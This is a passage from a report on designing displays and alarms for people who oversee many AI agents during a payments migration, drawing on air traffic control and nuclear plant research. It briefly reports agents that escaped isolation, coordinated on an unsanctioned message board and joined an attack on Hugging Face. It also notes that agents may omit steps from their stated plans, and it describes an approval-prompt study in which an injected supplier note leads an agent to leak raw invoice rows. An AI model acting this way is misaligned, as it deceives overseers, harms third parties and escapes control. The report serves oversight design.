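Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, after reviewing 240 testing practices. Outputs that are valid individually can conflict when agents work together, and some behaviour arises only in the group, so testing each agent alone would not reveal it. They add that delegation between agents shortens the time between a failure and its consequences. The paper analyses what existing tests assume and does not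 estimate how often such conflicts occur.

Other group risks involve no conflict between plans. Suppose the payments team sets an alarm for any agent that uses more than 10% of the computing budget. If all twelve agents use 9%, no alarm goes off, but together they need 108% of the budget, so it runs out before the move is complete. Lowering the limit to 8% would prevent this overspend but also raise alarms about agents whose tasks need more computing time. A running total of all the agents' use, compared with the work still to do, is a better warning sign.

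Group behaviour can also be far more dangerous than overspending. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Kluge points out that when control-room operators run separate but closely linked parts of a plant, each needs to know how their actions will affect the others' parts. Poor coordination can contribute to a shutdown. So the payments team's list should include some entries that belong to no single agent, such as total spending or tables that appear in more than one plan. A display made up only of one panel per agent would have no place to show these entries.

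### Whether there is enough time

An early sign is useful only if a person can do something about it before the lead time runs out. The team can test each event on its list with a simple sum:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < lead time

Agent 7's deletion has a lead time of 20 minutes from the moment the agent schedules it. Suppose an overseer needs 6 minutes to understand that the deletion would ruin agent 3's plan, and another 4 to decide what to do and do it. She must then notice the sign within the first 10 minutes, so someone has to look at the display at least every 10 minutes. An alarm that waited five minutes in a queue would still reach her with five minutes to spare, provided somebody had written a rule to raise it.

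The terms of the sum closely parallel a grouping used in nuclear safety research. Whaley, Xing and colleagues reviewed studies of human thinking for the US nuclear regulator and organised them under five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Teamwork has no separate term in the sum, but it takes time too. If the overseer who notices the deletion has to find the colleague who worked on agent 3's plan, the time spent searching counts as part of the time to understand.

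The team can estimate the times in a rehearsal, where it gives an overseer a trace from a past near miss, or one with a planted fault, and times each stage. It should plan around the slow results, because they matter most and an average hides them. If one overseer in ten needs 12 minutes to understand the conflict, she has to notice it within 4 minutes, not 10.

Intervening also takes longer than pressing a button. Kluge notes that in process plants, a control action may have no visible effect for seconds or minutes. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that correcting an agent mid-run was slow and unreliable, and one usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The payments team should therefore time how long it takes to cancel the deletion and confirm that the job is gone, rather than how long it takes to send agent 7 a message.

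When an event fails the test, a better display is one possible remedy. Showing the deletion and the undo plan together might cut the time to understand from 6 minutes to 2, which would give the overseer 14 minutes to notice. Delaying every deletion of a shared table by an hour would give her 50 minutes, even with the old display. She could also pause the job first and investigate afterwards.

Some events happen too fast for any display to help. Nobody can notice, understand and stop a password leak in under a second, so software has to block it. Idaho National Laboratory describes the same limit in nuclear plants, where managing certain upsets well sometimes depends on how quickly operators can diagnose the fault and act in the time available. It developed a computerised support system for operators partly for this reason.

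Agent 7's morning plan passes the test most easily because it gives about four hours of lead time, but it is the less dependable of the two signs of the deletion. An agent can leave a step out of its plan or add one later, and the developers would miss the change because they habitually treat plans as faithful accounts. The team should keep both signs on its list and make sure its overseers can still catch the deletion with only 20 minutes left.

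## Choosing what stays on screen, what is looked up and what raises an alarm

The payments team has listed the events it wants to foresee and must now decide how its overseers will learn of each one. They couldn't read a screen that showed everything, and setting an alarm for every event would recreate the queue. The closest direct evidence on what to display and what to leave in a log comes from air traffic control. In the 1990s, researchers took away some or all of controllers' paper flight strips and measured the effect.

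A paper flight strip shows one aircraft's flight plan and the instructions given to it. In the American centres that control aircraft between airports, a strip had up to 31 fields, such as call sign, altitude and route. Controllers kept the strips in a rack beside the radar screen, wrote each new instruction on them and rearranged them as traffic changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace the strips with an electronic list that showed less information. Some specialists feared that controllers who stopped handling strips would remember less about the traffic.

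### Strips with four fields instead of 31

Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested this fear on 20 instructors at the FAA's academy. Ten of them handled simulated traffic with ordinary strips. The other ten had strips that showed only call sign, aircraft type, assigned altitude and route. They could not write on these strips, and they could not move them because the researchers had glued the holders together. Both groups kept the radar, the radio and a keyboard that could call up any aircraft's full flight plan.

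Most measures showed no reliable difference. An expert observer criticised the two groups about equally often. Both groups took about 0.6 seconds per strip to search the rack and remembered similar numbers of aircraft. But with ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The restricted group was better at remembering and anticipating future actions. Three times, a pilot asked for something, such as a lower altitude, before the aircraft had entered the controller's airspace, so the controller had to remember the request and grant it later. Controllers with restricted strips remembered more of these requests. The researchers also paused the simulation and asked everyone to draw where the aircraft would fly over the next ten minutes. For the five aircraft they analysed, the restricted group had anticipated 80% of the turns it later ordered, compared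 with 52% for the other group.

The planning result is weaker than it looks, because controllers with restricted strips anticipated only two more turns than those with ordinary strips (16 against 14). The percentages differ mainly because the group with ordinary strips ordered more turns it had not planned (13 against 4). Those controllers may have planned badly, or they may have noticed sooner that a turn was necessary. In a separate scenario, controllers with restricted strips had about one more route change left to make at the end, which suggests that they were slower to act.

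The memory result is harder to dismiss. Vortac and colleagues suggest that controllers who no longer had to write on and sort strips could think further ahead about the traffic. But the restricted group answered the telephone no faster, so there was no direct sign of spare attention. For the payments team, the useful finding is that a permanent display can show far less than the full records. Experienced controllers did about as well with four facts per aircraft as with 31 when they could call up the rest.

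### Controllers with no strips

For *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) removed the strips completely. Twenty working controllers in Atlanta each handled 25 minutes of simulated traffic with strips and 25 minutes without. Without strips, they had a notepad and could still call up flight plans one at a time on a small screen.

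| Average per session | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plans looked up | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24.0 seconds | 34.9 seconds |
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |

Neither the expert's ratings of performance nor the controllers' ratings of their own workload differed reliably. Looking up flight plans probably caused the 11-second delay in granting requests, since a controller with strips could answer an unexpected question by glancing at the rack.

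Without paper strips, controllers made about 17 more lookups but spent nearly five minutes longer watching traffic on the radar, because they no longer had to read, mark and sort the strips. Several of them believed they had spent less time on the radar. A payments team could get a similarly wrong answer if it asked its overseers which display left them more time to watch the agents.

The experiment removed a display and a clerical duty together, so it cannot show the effect of removing either alone. The time Atlanta's controllers saved is a good reason to avoid a board that overseers must update by hand, but it is not evidence against a wall screen that draws on the agents' records, because such a screen would need no handwriting.

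Truitt's *Reduction of flight progress strip activity for en route air traffic control* tested a compromise at the Cleveland and Jacksonville centres. Controllers could remove a strip once they had the aircraft on radar and had spoken to its pilot, and they did not have to write down anything recorded elsewhere. They kept fewer strips and wrote less, with no measurable effect on performance or workload and no sign of extra lookups. The study had too few participants to balance the order of the two conditions, so practice could have hidden a small adverse effect.

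### The radar stayed on

In all these experiments the controllers kept their radar, which showed every aircraft's position and altitude. The experiments varied the amount of detail beside this permanent overview but never removed it. An overseer who has only a log search and a chat window lacks such an overview, so her position is closer to what the Atlanta controllers would have faced without either strips or radar.

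An experiment in Minneapolis is the closest to that case, because some of its aircraft flew outside radar coverage. In *Reduced Flight Progress Strips in En Route ATC Mixed Environments* (1998), Durso, Truitt and colleagues gave 20 pairs of controllers either full-sized strips or smaller ones, one inch by five, with several fields missing. In each pair, one controller watched the radar and the other managed the flight data.

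Expert observers recorded more problems in keeping the unseen aircraft apart when controllers used the smaller strips. Their critical comments rose from an average of 0.55 to 1.20 per session for the radar controllers, and from 0.15 to 0.75 for their partners. Control of the aircraft on radar did not get reliably worse. The observers also judged that radar controllers had a poorer grasp of the situation with the smaller strips, although the controllers rated their own performance about the same with both kinds.

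The smaller strips differed in several ways at once. They had less room for writing, used grey shading instead of red print and reached the controllers later. The researchers also ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some of the differences may be chance. Still, it makes sense that controllers could manage with poorer strips where the radar showed the same aircraft, and had more trouble where the strips were their main continuous record.

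Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had arranged their screens to show every session at a glance. Five of these split a screen between two to four agents, which made the windows so small that fine detail was easy to miss. Adding more agents would make this worse. The interface for long-running agents described in *AgentGUI* (2026) uses tabs instead. One tab gives an overview of the time an agent spends on each task, which the overseer has to look up when another tab is open.

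A radar display shows all the aircraft in one shared space, so a viewer can see when two are converging. The payments team's equivalent is the screen with a row for each group of tables.

### What a new display takes away

A better planning display can help people who already have an overview. In *Workload and Performance in FOPA*, Moertl, Canning and colleagues had 12 controllers merge several streams of aircraft into one, once with paper strips and once with an electronic organiser. In the organiser, controllers sorted aircraft into coloured blocks. The same colours appeared on the radar, so a change in the plan showed there immediately.

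With the organiser, controllers finished their first plan 323 seconds sooner on average. They and the colleague who carried out the plans rated planning and strategic awareness higher and workload lower. The advantage was clearest in the second half of the exercise, when controllers had to revise plans as traffic changed. But the organiser could propose a sequence automatically, and all but one of the controllers used this function. Some of the benefit, and probably much of the saved time, may come from this function rather than the linked colours.

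New displays also draw attention away from existing ones. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tracked the eyes of 16 controllers who worked with paper strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a tool that could also test planned changes. As the automation did more, the controllers who managed flight data looked at it more and at the radar less. Situation awareness tended to fall. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they judged it better in the more automated conditions. The controllers were also new to the tool, so practice might have restored some of their awareness.

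When the payments team adds a panel, it should therefore consider what its overseers will stop looking at. A chart of test results may be useful and still do harm if it draws their attention away from the row showing the deletion.

### When easy access weakens memory

A serious argument against keeping information always in view is that an overseer then has little reason to learn it, and she may plan less because she can always look. Slightly increasing the time and effort needed to get a piece of information, known as its access cost, can improve memory.

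Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, asked 48 students to copy patterns of ten coloured blocks from one window to another. Some students could always see the pattern, others had to move the mouse over a grey mask to uncover it, and a third group also had to wait one second. In surprise memory tests, students recalled more blocks the harder the pattern had been to see. In a later experiment, making information harder to access also helped people remember what they had meant to do before an interruption. The main drawback was slower work.

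Gray and Fu (2004) attribute such results to people trying to save time. Even a small delay can make it quicker to rely on imperfect memory than to check perfect information on a screen. Patrick, Morgan and Smy report in *Exploiting the Soft Constraints Hypothesis to Mitigate Interruption Effects* that people doing problem-solving tasks also planned more before acting when information was harder to access.

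These tasks are a poor model for overseeing agents for two reasons. First, the coloured pattern stayed the same while a student copied it, so whatever the student memorised correctly remained correct. An overseer who memorised agent 7's jobs at the start of the fifth hour would be wrong as soon as the agent scheduled the deletion, and she would get no warning. Second, the students had to look at the pattern to finish, whereas an overseer can finish her shift without ever opening agent 7's trace, so making the trace harder to open may leave her knowing less.

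The argument does apply to facts that stay the same. Before the move begins, the overseers should learn why the old tables matter and when the company can safely give them up. The screen can then be used mainly to show what changes.

Memory also limits how many facts someone can compare. In *The Keyhole Effect*, Reddy (2026) argues that a chat window is like a keyhole, because it shows one small part of a large situation at a time. He proposes a simple measure of overload:

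O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of facts a person needs, v is the number she can see at once, and W is the number she can hold in mind, which he puts at about four. Suppose judging agent 7's deletion takes six facts: which tables the job will delete, when it will run, which plan needs those tables, how long it will need them, whether a backup exists and how long restoring it would take. If a chat reply shows only one of these, she has to remember the other five, which is one more than she can hold in mind (6 − 1 − 4 = 1). If a screen shows four, she has to remember only two.

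The formula is a hypothesis that Reddy has not tested. It also implies that adding facts to a screen never makes it worse, which is wrong for a screen of fixed size, as the developers with shrinking windows found. The formula is most useful as a reminder to count the facts that overseers must see together.

### How often people need to look

Even a permanent display is useful only if people look at it often enough. In a classic experiment, John Senders asked five people to watch six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated it with modern eye-tracking equipment in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018) and confirmed his main finding, that people look more often at dials that change faster.

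Senders based his rule on a theorem from signal processing. To reconstruct a signal whose fastest component completes W cycles per second, one must sample it at least 2W times per second. An observer therefore had to look at his slowest dial, at 0.03 cycles per second, about every 17 seconds, and at his fastest, at 0.48, about once a second.

People look at faster dials more often, as the rule requires, but not at the required rates. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) showed 33 students the same kinds of dials. The lines they fitted to the results imply that, on average, students looked at the slowest dial about every four seconds and the fastest about every two. They looked at the slowest dial much more often than they needed to and the fastest about half as often as the rule requires.

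In half the trials of the same experiment, an eye tracker hid every dial except the one the student was looking at. Students caught 31.1% of threshold crossings in those trials, compared with 46.8% when all six dials were visible, and their looks followed the dials' speeds much less closely. Evidently, they had been noticing fast pointers out of the corner of the eye when they could see every dial. Someone who opens one trace at a time loses such cues about where to look next.

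The students also pressed the key wrongly about half as often when they saw one dial, so some of the drop in detection came from greater caution. Each trial lasted only a minute, and students in both conditions distributed their looks better by the end. People who watch the same display for weeks may learn where to look without using peripheral vision.

An agent's actions don't vary continuously like a pointer's position, so the team can't apply 2W directly to a scheduled deletion. In practice, the gap between looks at an agent must be shorter than the time allowed for noticing an event. The lead-time test gives an overseer 10 minutes to notice agent 7's deletion. If each of the twelve agents could produce such an event, she would need 72 looks an hour, which at 90 seconds per trace would take 108 minutes of reading.

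### Why people look where they do

The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed with colleagues, adds three influences to the speed of change. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common way to write it is:

P = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P is how likely someone is to look at an area. S is the area's salience, or how strongly it stands out, EF is the effort of looking there, EX is how often the person expects something new there, and V is how much the information matters. The lower-case letters are weights. This formula describes where people do look. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of the field, distinguishes it from a version for where people should look, which leaves out salience and effort and keeps only how often information arrives, how relevant it is and how important the task is.

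All four influences make the overseer less likely to notice the deletion in agent 7's trace. The entry looks like every other line, so its salience is low. Reading it takes effort, because she must leave what she is doing and open the trace. She expects to find little there, because the agent has worked normally for hours. The deletion matters a great deal, but she does not know that until she connects it to agent 3's plan.

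A permanent display mostly lowers the effort of checking information. The designer can also make each event as noticeable as it is important, which is harder than making things bright. Movement attracts the eye, so twelve scrolling traces would draw overseers to whichever agent was writing fastest. A better screen would keep routine progress still and pale, and save strong colour and movement for marks that show a conflict with a plan.

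Position also affects effort. Eisma and colleagues found that students distributed their looks best when the fastest dials were in the middle, and much less well when they were at the edges. The payments team should group the rows that change most often and the rows that overseers need to compare near the centre.

### Twelve traces or one overview

The payments team can estimate whether an overview would beat regular lookups before it builds one. Suppose one overseer opens the twelve traces in turn and spends 90 seconds on each, so she returns to agent 7 every 18 minutes. If agent 7 schedules the deletion at a random point in that cycle, the chance that she opens its trace within the next 10 minutes is 10/18, or about 56%. If she then has a 90% chance of spotting the problem, her chance of noticing it in time is 0.56 × 0.9, or about 50%.

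Suppose instead that she scans an overview every five minutes. She sees less detail, so her chance of spotting the problem in any one scan is only 0.6. But two scans fall within the 10 minutes, and she misses the problem in both only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so her chance of noticing it is 84%.

If q is the chance per scan, the two methods are equal when 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.5, so q is about 0.29. The overview can therefore do as well as reading the trace even if one scan is less than a third as reliable, because she looks at the overview more often.

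The weakest assumption is that the two scans are independent. Someone who mistakes the mark for routine tidying may do so again five minutes later. If a mark missed once is always missed, the chance falls to 60%, and the overview beats the lookups only when q is above 0.5. The chance also falls to 60% if she is busy and skips one of the scans.

The assumed 0.9 favours the lookups, because agent 7's trace contains only half of the conflict. However, if the team's three overseers divided the traces, each would check four agents in a six-minute cycle, and the chance of noticing the conflict in time would rise to 96%, higher than for one person with the overview. But the overseer reading agent 7's trace may never have opened agent 3's plan. If this cuts her chance of recognising the problem to 0.5 per reading, the chance of noticing in time falls to 67%. All three would also have to read traces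 for the whole eight hours, whereas a 30-second scan of the overview every five minutes takes a tenth of one person's time.

Lookups work much better when there is more time. Agent 7's morning plan gives about four hours' notice, enough for one overseer to look up all twelve agents 13 times. An overview is most valuable for events that leave less time than a full round of lookups takes.

The probabilities are invented, and the team should replace them with its own results from rehearsals. If overseers spot the conflict in only one scan in five, the team should improve the display or go back to reading traces.

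### A rule for dividing the information

For each event on its list, the team can first ask whether software can recognise it reliably, with few enough false alarms that people will still respond. If so, the software should block the action when the harm would come too fast for a person to respond, and raise an alarm when a person has time.

When software cannot reliably recognise the event, the team should compare how long overseers have to notice it with how long a full round of lookups takes. If overseers have less time than that, the event belongs on the permanent display. If they have much more, a scheduled lookup is enough. Details that overseers need only after noticing something can stay in the log, preferably one click from the mark they noticed.

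| Information | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to send a password to a public website | Software blocks it | The harm takes less than a second |
| The number of payments accepted differs from the number stored | Alarm | The rule is exact, and a person must find the cause |
| Planned deletions and undo plans for each group of tables | Permanent display | The meaning depends on several agents, and there are 10 minutes to notice |
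| Spending compared with the share of tables copied | Lookup every half hour, or the permanent display if there is room | There are about two hours to act |
| The agents' morning plans | Lookup before the move starts and after any change | There are about four hours to act |
| Full traces and the text of commands | Lookup from a mark on the display | Overseers need them to investigate |

Some events should both appear on screen and be able to trigger an alarm. Once the team has recorded which plans need which tables, software can compare every scheduled deletion with that record and raise an alarm if they conflict. The alarm would miss a dependency that nobody had recorded, but the deletion would still appear on the old tables' row, where an overseer who knew about agent 3's plan could question it.

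An alarm should also help the overseer decide what to do. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, a 2026 study of simulated military command, found that participants noticed more events when a sound accompanied the visual cue, but noticing more did not reliably lead to more decisions. It suggests showing possible responses along with the warning. For the deletion, the alarm could show agent 3's plan, the minutes remaining and a button that pauses the job.

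After the first few days, the team can count lookups, as Albright and colleagues did, and use the counts to adjust what stays on screen and what is looked up. If overseers look up the same fact many times in a shift, it probably belongs on the screen. A low count is harder to interpret, because overseers won't look up a danger they don't suspect. Overseers could also hide items they have finished with, much as Truitt's controllers removed strips.

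The division can also go out of date during a single run. *Calm Agent* (2026), which proposes a display for people who check on an agent only now and then, points out that the relevant information depends on the goal and can change as the agent works. If an agent creates a new table partway through a run, the screen should automatically give it a row and mark it as unclassified until an overseer has checked which plans depend on it.

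## Drawing limits and consequences so they can be seen

The payments team has decided to keep planned deletions and undo plans on its permanent display. It must now draw them so that an overseer can see a conflict without working it out. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for a similar problem in power stations and other complex workplaces, where operators rely on a display because they can't see the process they control.

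*The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about tying shoes. Someone types commands to two robot arms while watching 15 dials, which give the three coordinates of the shoe, each lace and each arm. Even if every reading is accurate, this everyday task becomes extremely hard, and the person might not notice a broken lace. The payments team would have much the same difficulty with twelve status panels, one for each agent.

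### Skill, rule and knowledge

The method builds on Rasmussen's distinction between three ways people guide their behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and takes almost no conscious thought, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known response. For example, an overseer pauses agent 5 because it has failed the same test three times. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. People need it when a situation is new, but it takes more effort and they make more mistakes. An overseer would have to reason this way the first time they saw one agent's clean-up threaten another's undo plan.

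Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, argue that a display should support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. They derive three design principles from these goals, one for each kind of behaviour.

To support skill, the designer should let operators act directly on what they see, for example by dragging a valve's pointer instead of typing a command. To support rule-following, the designer should give each limit in the work a consistent visible form, so operators can respond to how the screen looks. To support reasoning, the designer should take the screen's contents from the abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then trace a missed goal down to a faulty part without remembering how the whole plant fits together.

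The second principle matters most in the payments case. If a deletion that endangers a plan always appears as a mark cutting through a bar, an overseer who has learned the pattern can apply a rule instead of reasoning through the problem.

### A funnel that shows a leak

Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated the method on DURESS, a simulation of a small water-heating plant. Two streams of water feed two tanks, and the operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters. One tank must stay at 40°C and the other at 20°C, and both must supply as much water as the simulation demands. A conventional display would show a diagram of the pipes with the settings, water levels and temperatures written beside them.

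The water in each tank obeys conservation of mass:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

V is the volume of water in the tank, W_in and W_out are the masses flowing in and out each second, and ρ is the density of water. If 6 kilograms flow in and 8 flow out each second, the tank should lose about 2 litres a second. An operator with separate dials has to subtract one flow reading from the other and then check whether the level is falling at that rate.

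Vicente and Rasmussen drew this equation as a funnel. The width of the top edge shows the inflow, the width of the bottom edge shows the outflow, and a scale at the side shows how much water the tank holds. A line joins the two edges, and its slope shows how fast the level should be changing. When inflow equals outflow, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. If the level sinks anyway, water is leaking or a sensor is wrong, and the operator can see this without arithmetic.

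To show its own conservation rule, the payments team should plot the number of missing payments as a line that stays flat at zero and steps up visibly for each one. A funnel with accepted payments at the top and recorded payments at the bottom would hide small losses. If 2 of 10,000 payments were missing, a top edge 20 centimetres wide would be only 0.04 millimetres wider than the bottom edge, and nobody would see the difference. Whatever shape the designer chooses, the smallest harmful departure from the rule has to be large enough to see.

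Vicente and Rasmussen presented their DURESS display as a prototype for later experiments. They argued that a designer can settle a display's contents by analysis and needs experiments only to find the best form for the graphics. That seems too confident. The review *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test in which people did worse with an ecological display for anaesthetists than with an ordinary patient monitor. Everyone using the ordinary monitor identified a case of blood loss, but three people using the ecological display did not. The designers then interviewed anaesthetists, rearranged the screen and removed the temperature and fluid graphics, which had attracted little interest.

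### Before the first alarm

A much more realistic test used a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from a working plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew handled six incidents and used three kinds of display: screen versions of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some extra graphics and small trend charts, and ecological displays of the turbine side of the plant. All three had the same alarms. Plant procedures covered only three of the six incidents. An expert scored the turbine operators by comparing their actions with ideal solutions that specialists had written beforehand.

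The ecological displays helped only in incidents that no procedure covered, and only during the five to ten minutes before the first alarm. Otherwise, the differences between displays were negligible. The researchers had expected the ecological displays to help with unfamiliar problems after the alarm as well.

The pattern was statistically significant and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores, after adjusting for workload. However, the study had only six crews, and each crew used each display only once in each kind of incident. The expert who scored the crews presumably also knew which display they were using. The finding is still highly relevant to the payments case, because agent 7's deletion is an unexpected event that triggers no alarm.

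Results for situation awareness were mixed. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested six crews from the Swedish plant Forsmark 3, probably in the same experiment. Operators new to the ecological displays had about the same awareness with them as with traditional displays. In a separate analysis of the simulator study, Catherine Burns and others on the team found better awareness with the ecological displays, but only in events that the plant's designers had not planned for and the procedures did not cover. The team recommended adding task-based displays for situations in which operators follow a procedure.

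The payments team can divide the work in a similar way. For a fault with a known response, such as a full disk, a checklist beside the alarm will probably help more than a diagram of the whole move.

### Tracing bad advice to its source

Overseers also need to notice when a recommendation rests on wrong data. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 16 students and staff supervised simulated air traffic. Software occasionally proposed a new course or speed for an aircraft and carried out the change after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

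All 16 participants had an ecological display. When they selected an aircraft, a ring appeared around it, and triangles inside the ring marked the combinations of direction and speed that would bring it too close to another aircraft. Eight of them could also click a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This put its triangle in the wrong place and made three of the software's four proposals wrong. In complex traffic, participants with the highlighting were better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

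Better diagnosis did not reliably lead to better decisions. The group with highlighting did not reject significantly more of the wrong proposals, and in simpler traffic with a fault it took longer to respond. Many participants used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain manual control of an aircraft. Only three participants found the most efficient way to search, clicking on the nearby triangles first and then pointing at the remaining aircraft, and two of them rejected most of the bad advice. Both groups had the ring and triangles, so the experiment measured the value of the highlighting, not of ecological displays in general.

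On the payments screen, selecting agent 7's deletion should therefore highlight agent 3's undo plan, and vice versa. The overseers should practise both selections before the move, since most of the Delft participants did not discover the best method on their own.

Noticing a fault and explaining it may also call for different layouts. In an earlier experiment by Burns on a simulated fossil-fuel power station, people detected sensor failures fastest with a display that did little to integrate related information, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. The participants were university students, and Lau and colleagues point out that plant operators may behave differently. When the payments team compares layouts, it should time noticing and explaining separately, because a layout that speeds up one may slow down the other.

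### The same facts, arranged by consequence

In November 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reported a test of a similar idea on approval prompts for AI agents. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. As with agent 7's deletion, someone can see the harm only by connecting the request with other information.

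The researchers divided 80 volunteers evenly among four interfaces. Each person ruled on 12 requests, 6 safe and 6 unsafe, which made 960 decisions in all.

| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
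| Log | The user's original instruction and every earlier step as well, in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The last two rows are the important comparison because those interfaces contained the same facts. The consequence view quoted the user's instruction, listed the exact action and stated its combined effect in a sentence or two: the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass them to the auditor. It highlighted the earlier steps that supported this statement and left the reviewer to judge whether the action broke the instruction.

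People approved 10 fewer unsafe requests with the consequence view than with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Arranging the facts this way probably helped, but it may have made no difference. Decisions were also about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference only just excluded zero. Giving people the facts at all made a larger difference, since those with the log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than those with the ordinary prompt.

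The consequence view did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. The researchers suggest that one statement may compress a long chain too much, and that a small diagram of the links might work better. The payments conflict involves such a chain, from the deletion through the old tables to the undo plan. A diagram seems worth trying there, but the study did not test one.

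The study's conditions also differed from the payments team's. Half the requests were unsafe, compared with one in 480 in the payments queue, and the prompts appeared only when someone had to decide. The study therefore tests how to arrange information, not whether displaying it permanently would help.

### Showing plans and predictions

A display can also show an agent's wider plan and the outcomes it predicts. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of agent transparency, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first level covers what the agent is doing and intends to do, the second covers its reasons, and the third covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

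Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. Participants chose better when the display added the agent's reasons, and better still when it also added predictions. Neither addition slowed them down or increased their workload. However, the agent always gave participants two plans to choose between, whereas someone overseeing twelve agents first has to notice that a decision is needed.

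Evidence from other displays is less consistent. *The Influence of Presentation Frames of Visualization Information for Safety* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested safety displays built around perception, comprehension and projection with 166 people in three groups. The design that went as far as projection improved situation awareness. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* compared a conventional and a virtual-reality interface, each with and without predictions. With predictions, awareness was slightly higher in virtual reality and slightly lower on the conventional screen, but neither difference was reliable.

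So the payments team shouldn't add forecasts everywhere. A forecast is most useful where the current value looks harmless but the trend looks worrying, as with the computing budget. The screen could extend the spending line to the expected end of the copying, with a widening band to show the growing uncertainty. Software should calculate the forecast from measured spending rather than the agents' own estimates.

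### The payments team's screen

The overview builds on the layout with a row for each group of tables and time running to the right. The backups and the computing budget also get rows, because the agents share them. Agents have no rows, and their numbers appear instead beside the actions they plan. A vertical line near the left edge marks the present.

The team must decide how much of the screen to give each part of the move. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) conclude from their displays for pilots and controllers that a designer has to choose which time spans to support. Avoiding a mountain takes seconds and needs different information from planning a flight, which takes hours. On a screen 160 centimetres wide, an even eight-hour scale would give agent 7's 20 minutes less than 7 centimetres. Giving half the screen to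 the next hour and half to the rest of the move would increase that to nearly 27 centimetres. A clear dividing line should show where the scale changes.

A bar shows how long a plan needs something, so agent 3's bar runs to the end of the eighth hour. An open circle marks a planned action that the team could reverse, such as changing a setting, and a solid black diamond marks one that it could not, such as permanently deleting tables. Because shape distinguishes the two, the team can save colour for conflicts.

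When agent 7 schedules its deletion, a diamond appears on the old tables' row, and a vertical line drops from it through agent 3's bar. The bar turns red and hollow to the right of that line because agent 3's plan would not work after the deletion. A label shows that agent 3 cannot undo the move after this deletion, and that the time left is 20 minutes.

An overseer can see the clash without reading either agent's plan. The day's harmless deletions also appear as diamonds, but they do not cut through a bar.

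She can also select the diamond to see the exact command and agent 3's plan, and a button beside it pauses the job. If she drags the diamond past the end of the bar, the deletion moves to a time after the eighth hour. The diamond should settle in its new place only when the scheduler, the program that runs timed jobs, confirms the change. Otherwise the screen could show a safe schedule while the deletion was still due to run at its original time.

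Below the rows, one strip shows the number of missing payments and another shows spending against the share of tables copied. The display keeps its alarm for missing payments, and the first strip helps an overseer see when payments began to go missing and what the agents were doing at the time.

### Company rules in place of physical laws

A serious objection to using the method for software is that company rules, unlike physical laws, can change during a move. Vicente and Rasmussen relied on physical laws because these still hold when equipment fails in a way nobody foresaw. A display based on physical laws should therefore remain useful during such a failure, but this isn't guaranteed for one based on company rules.

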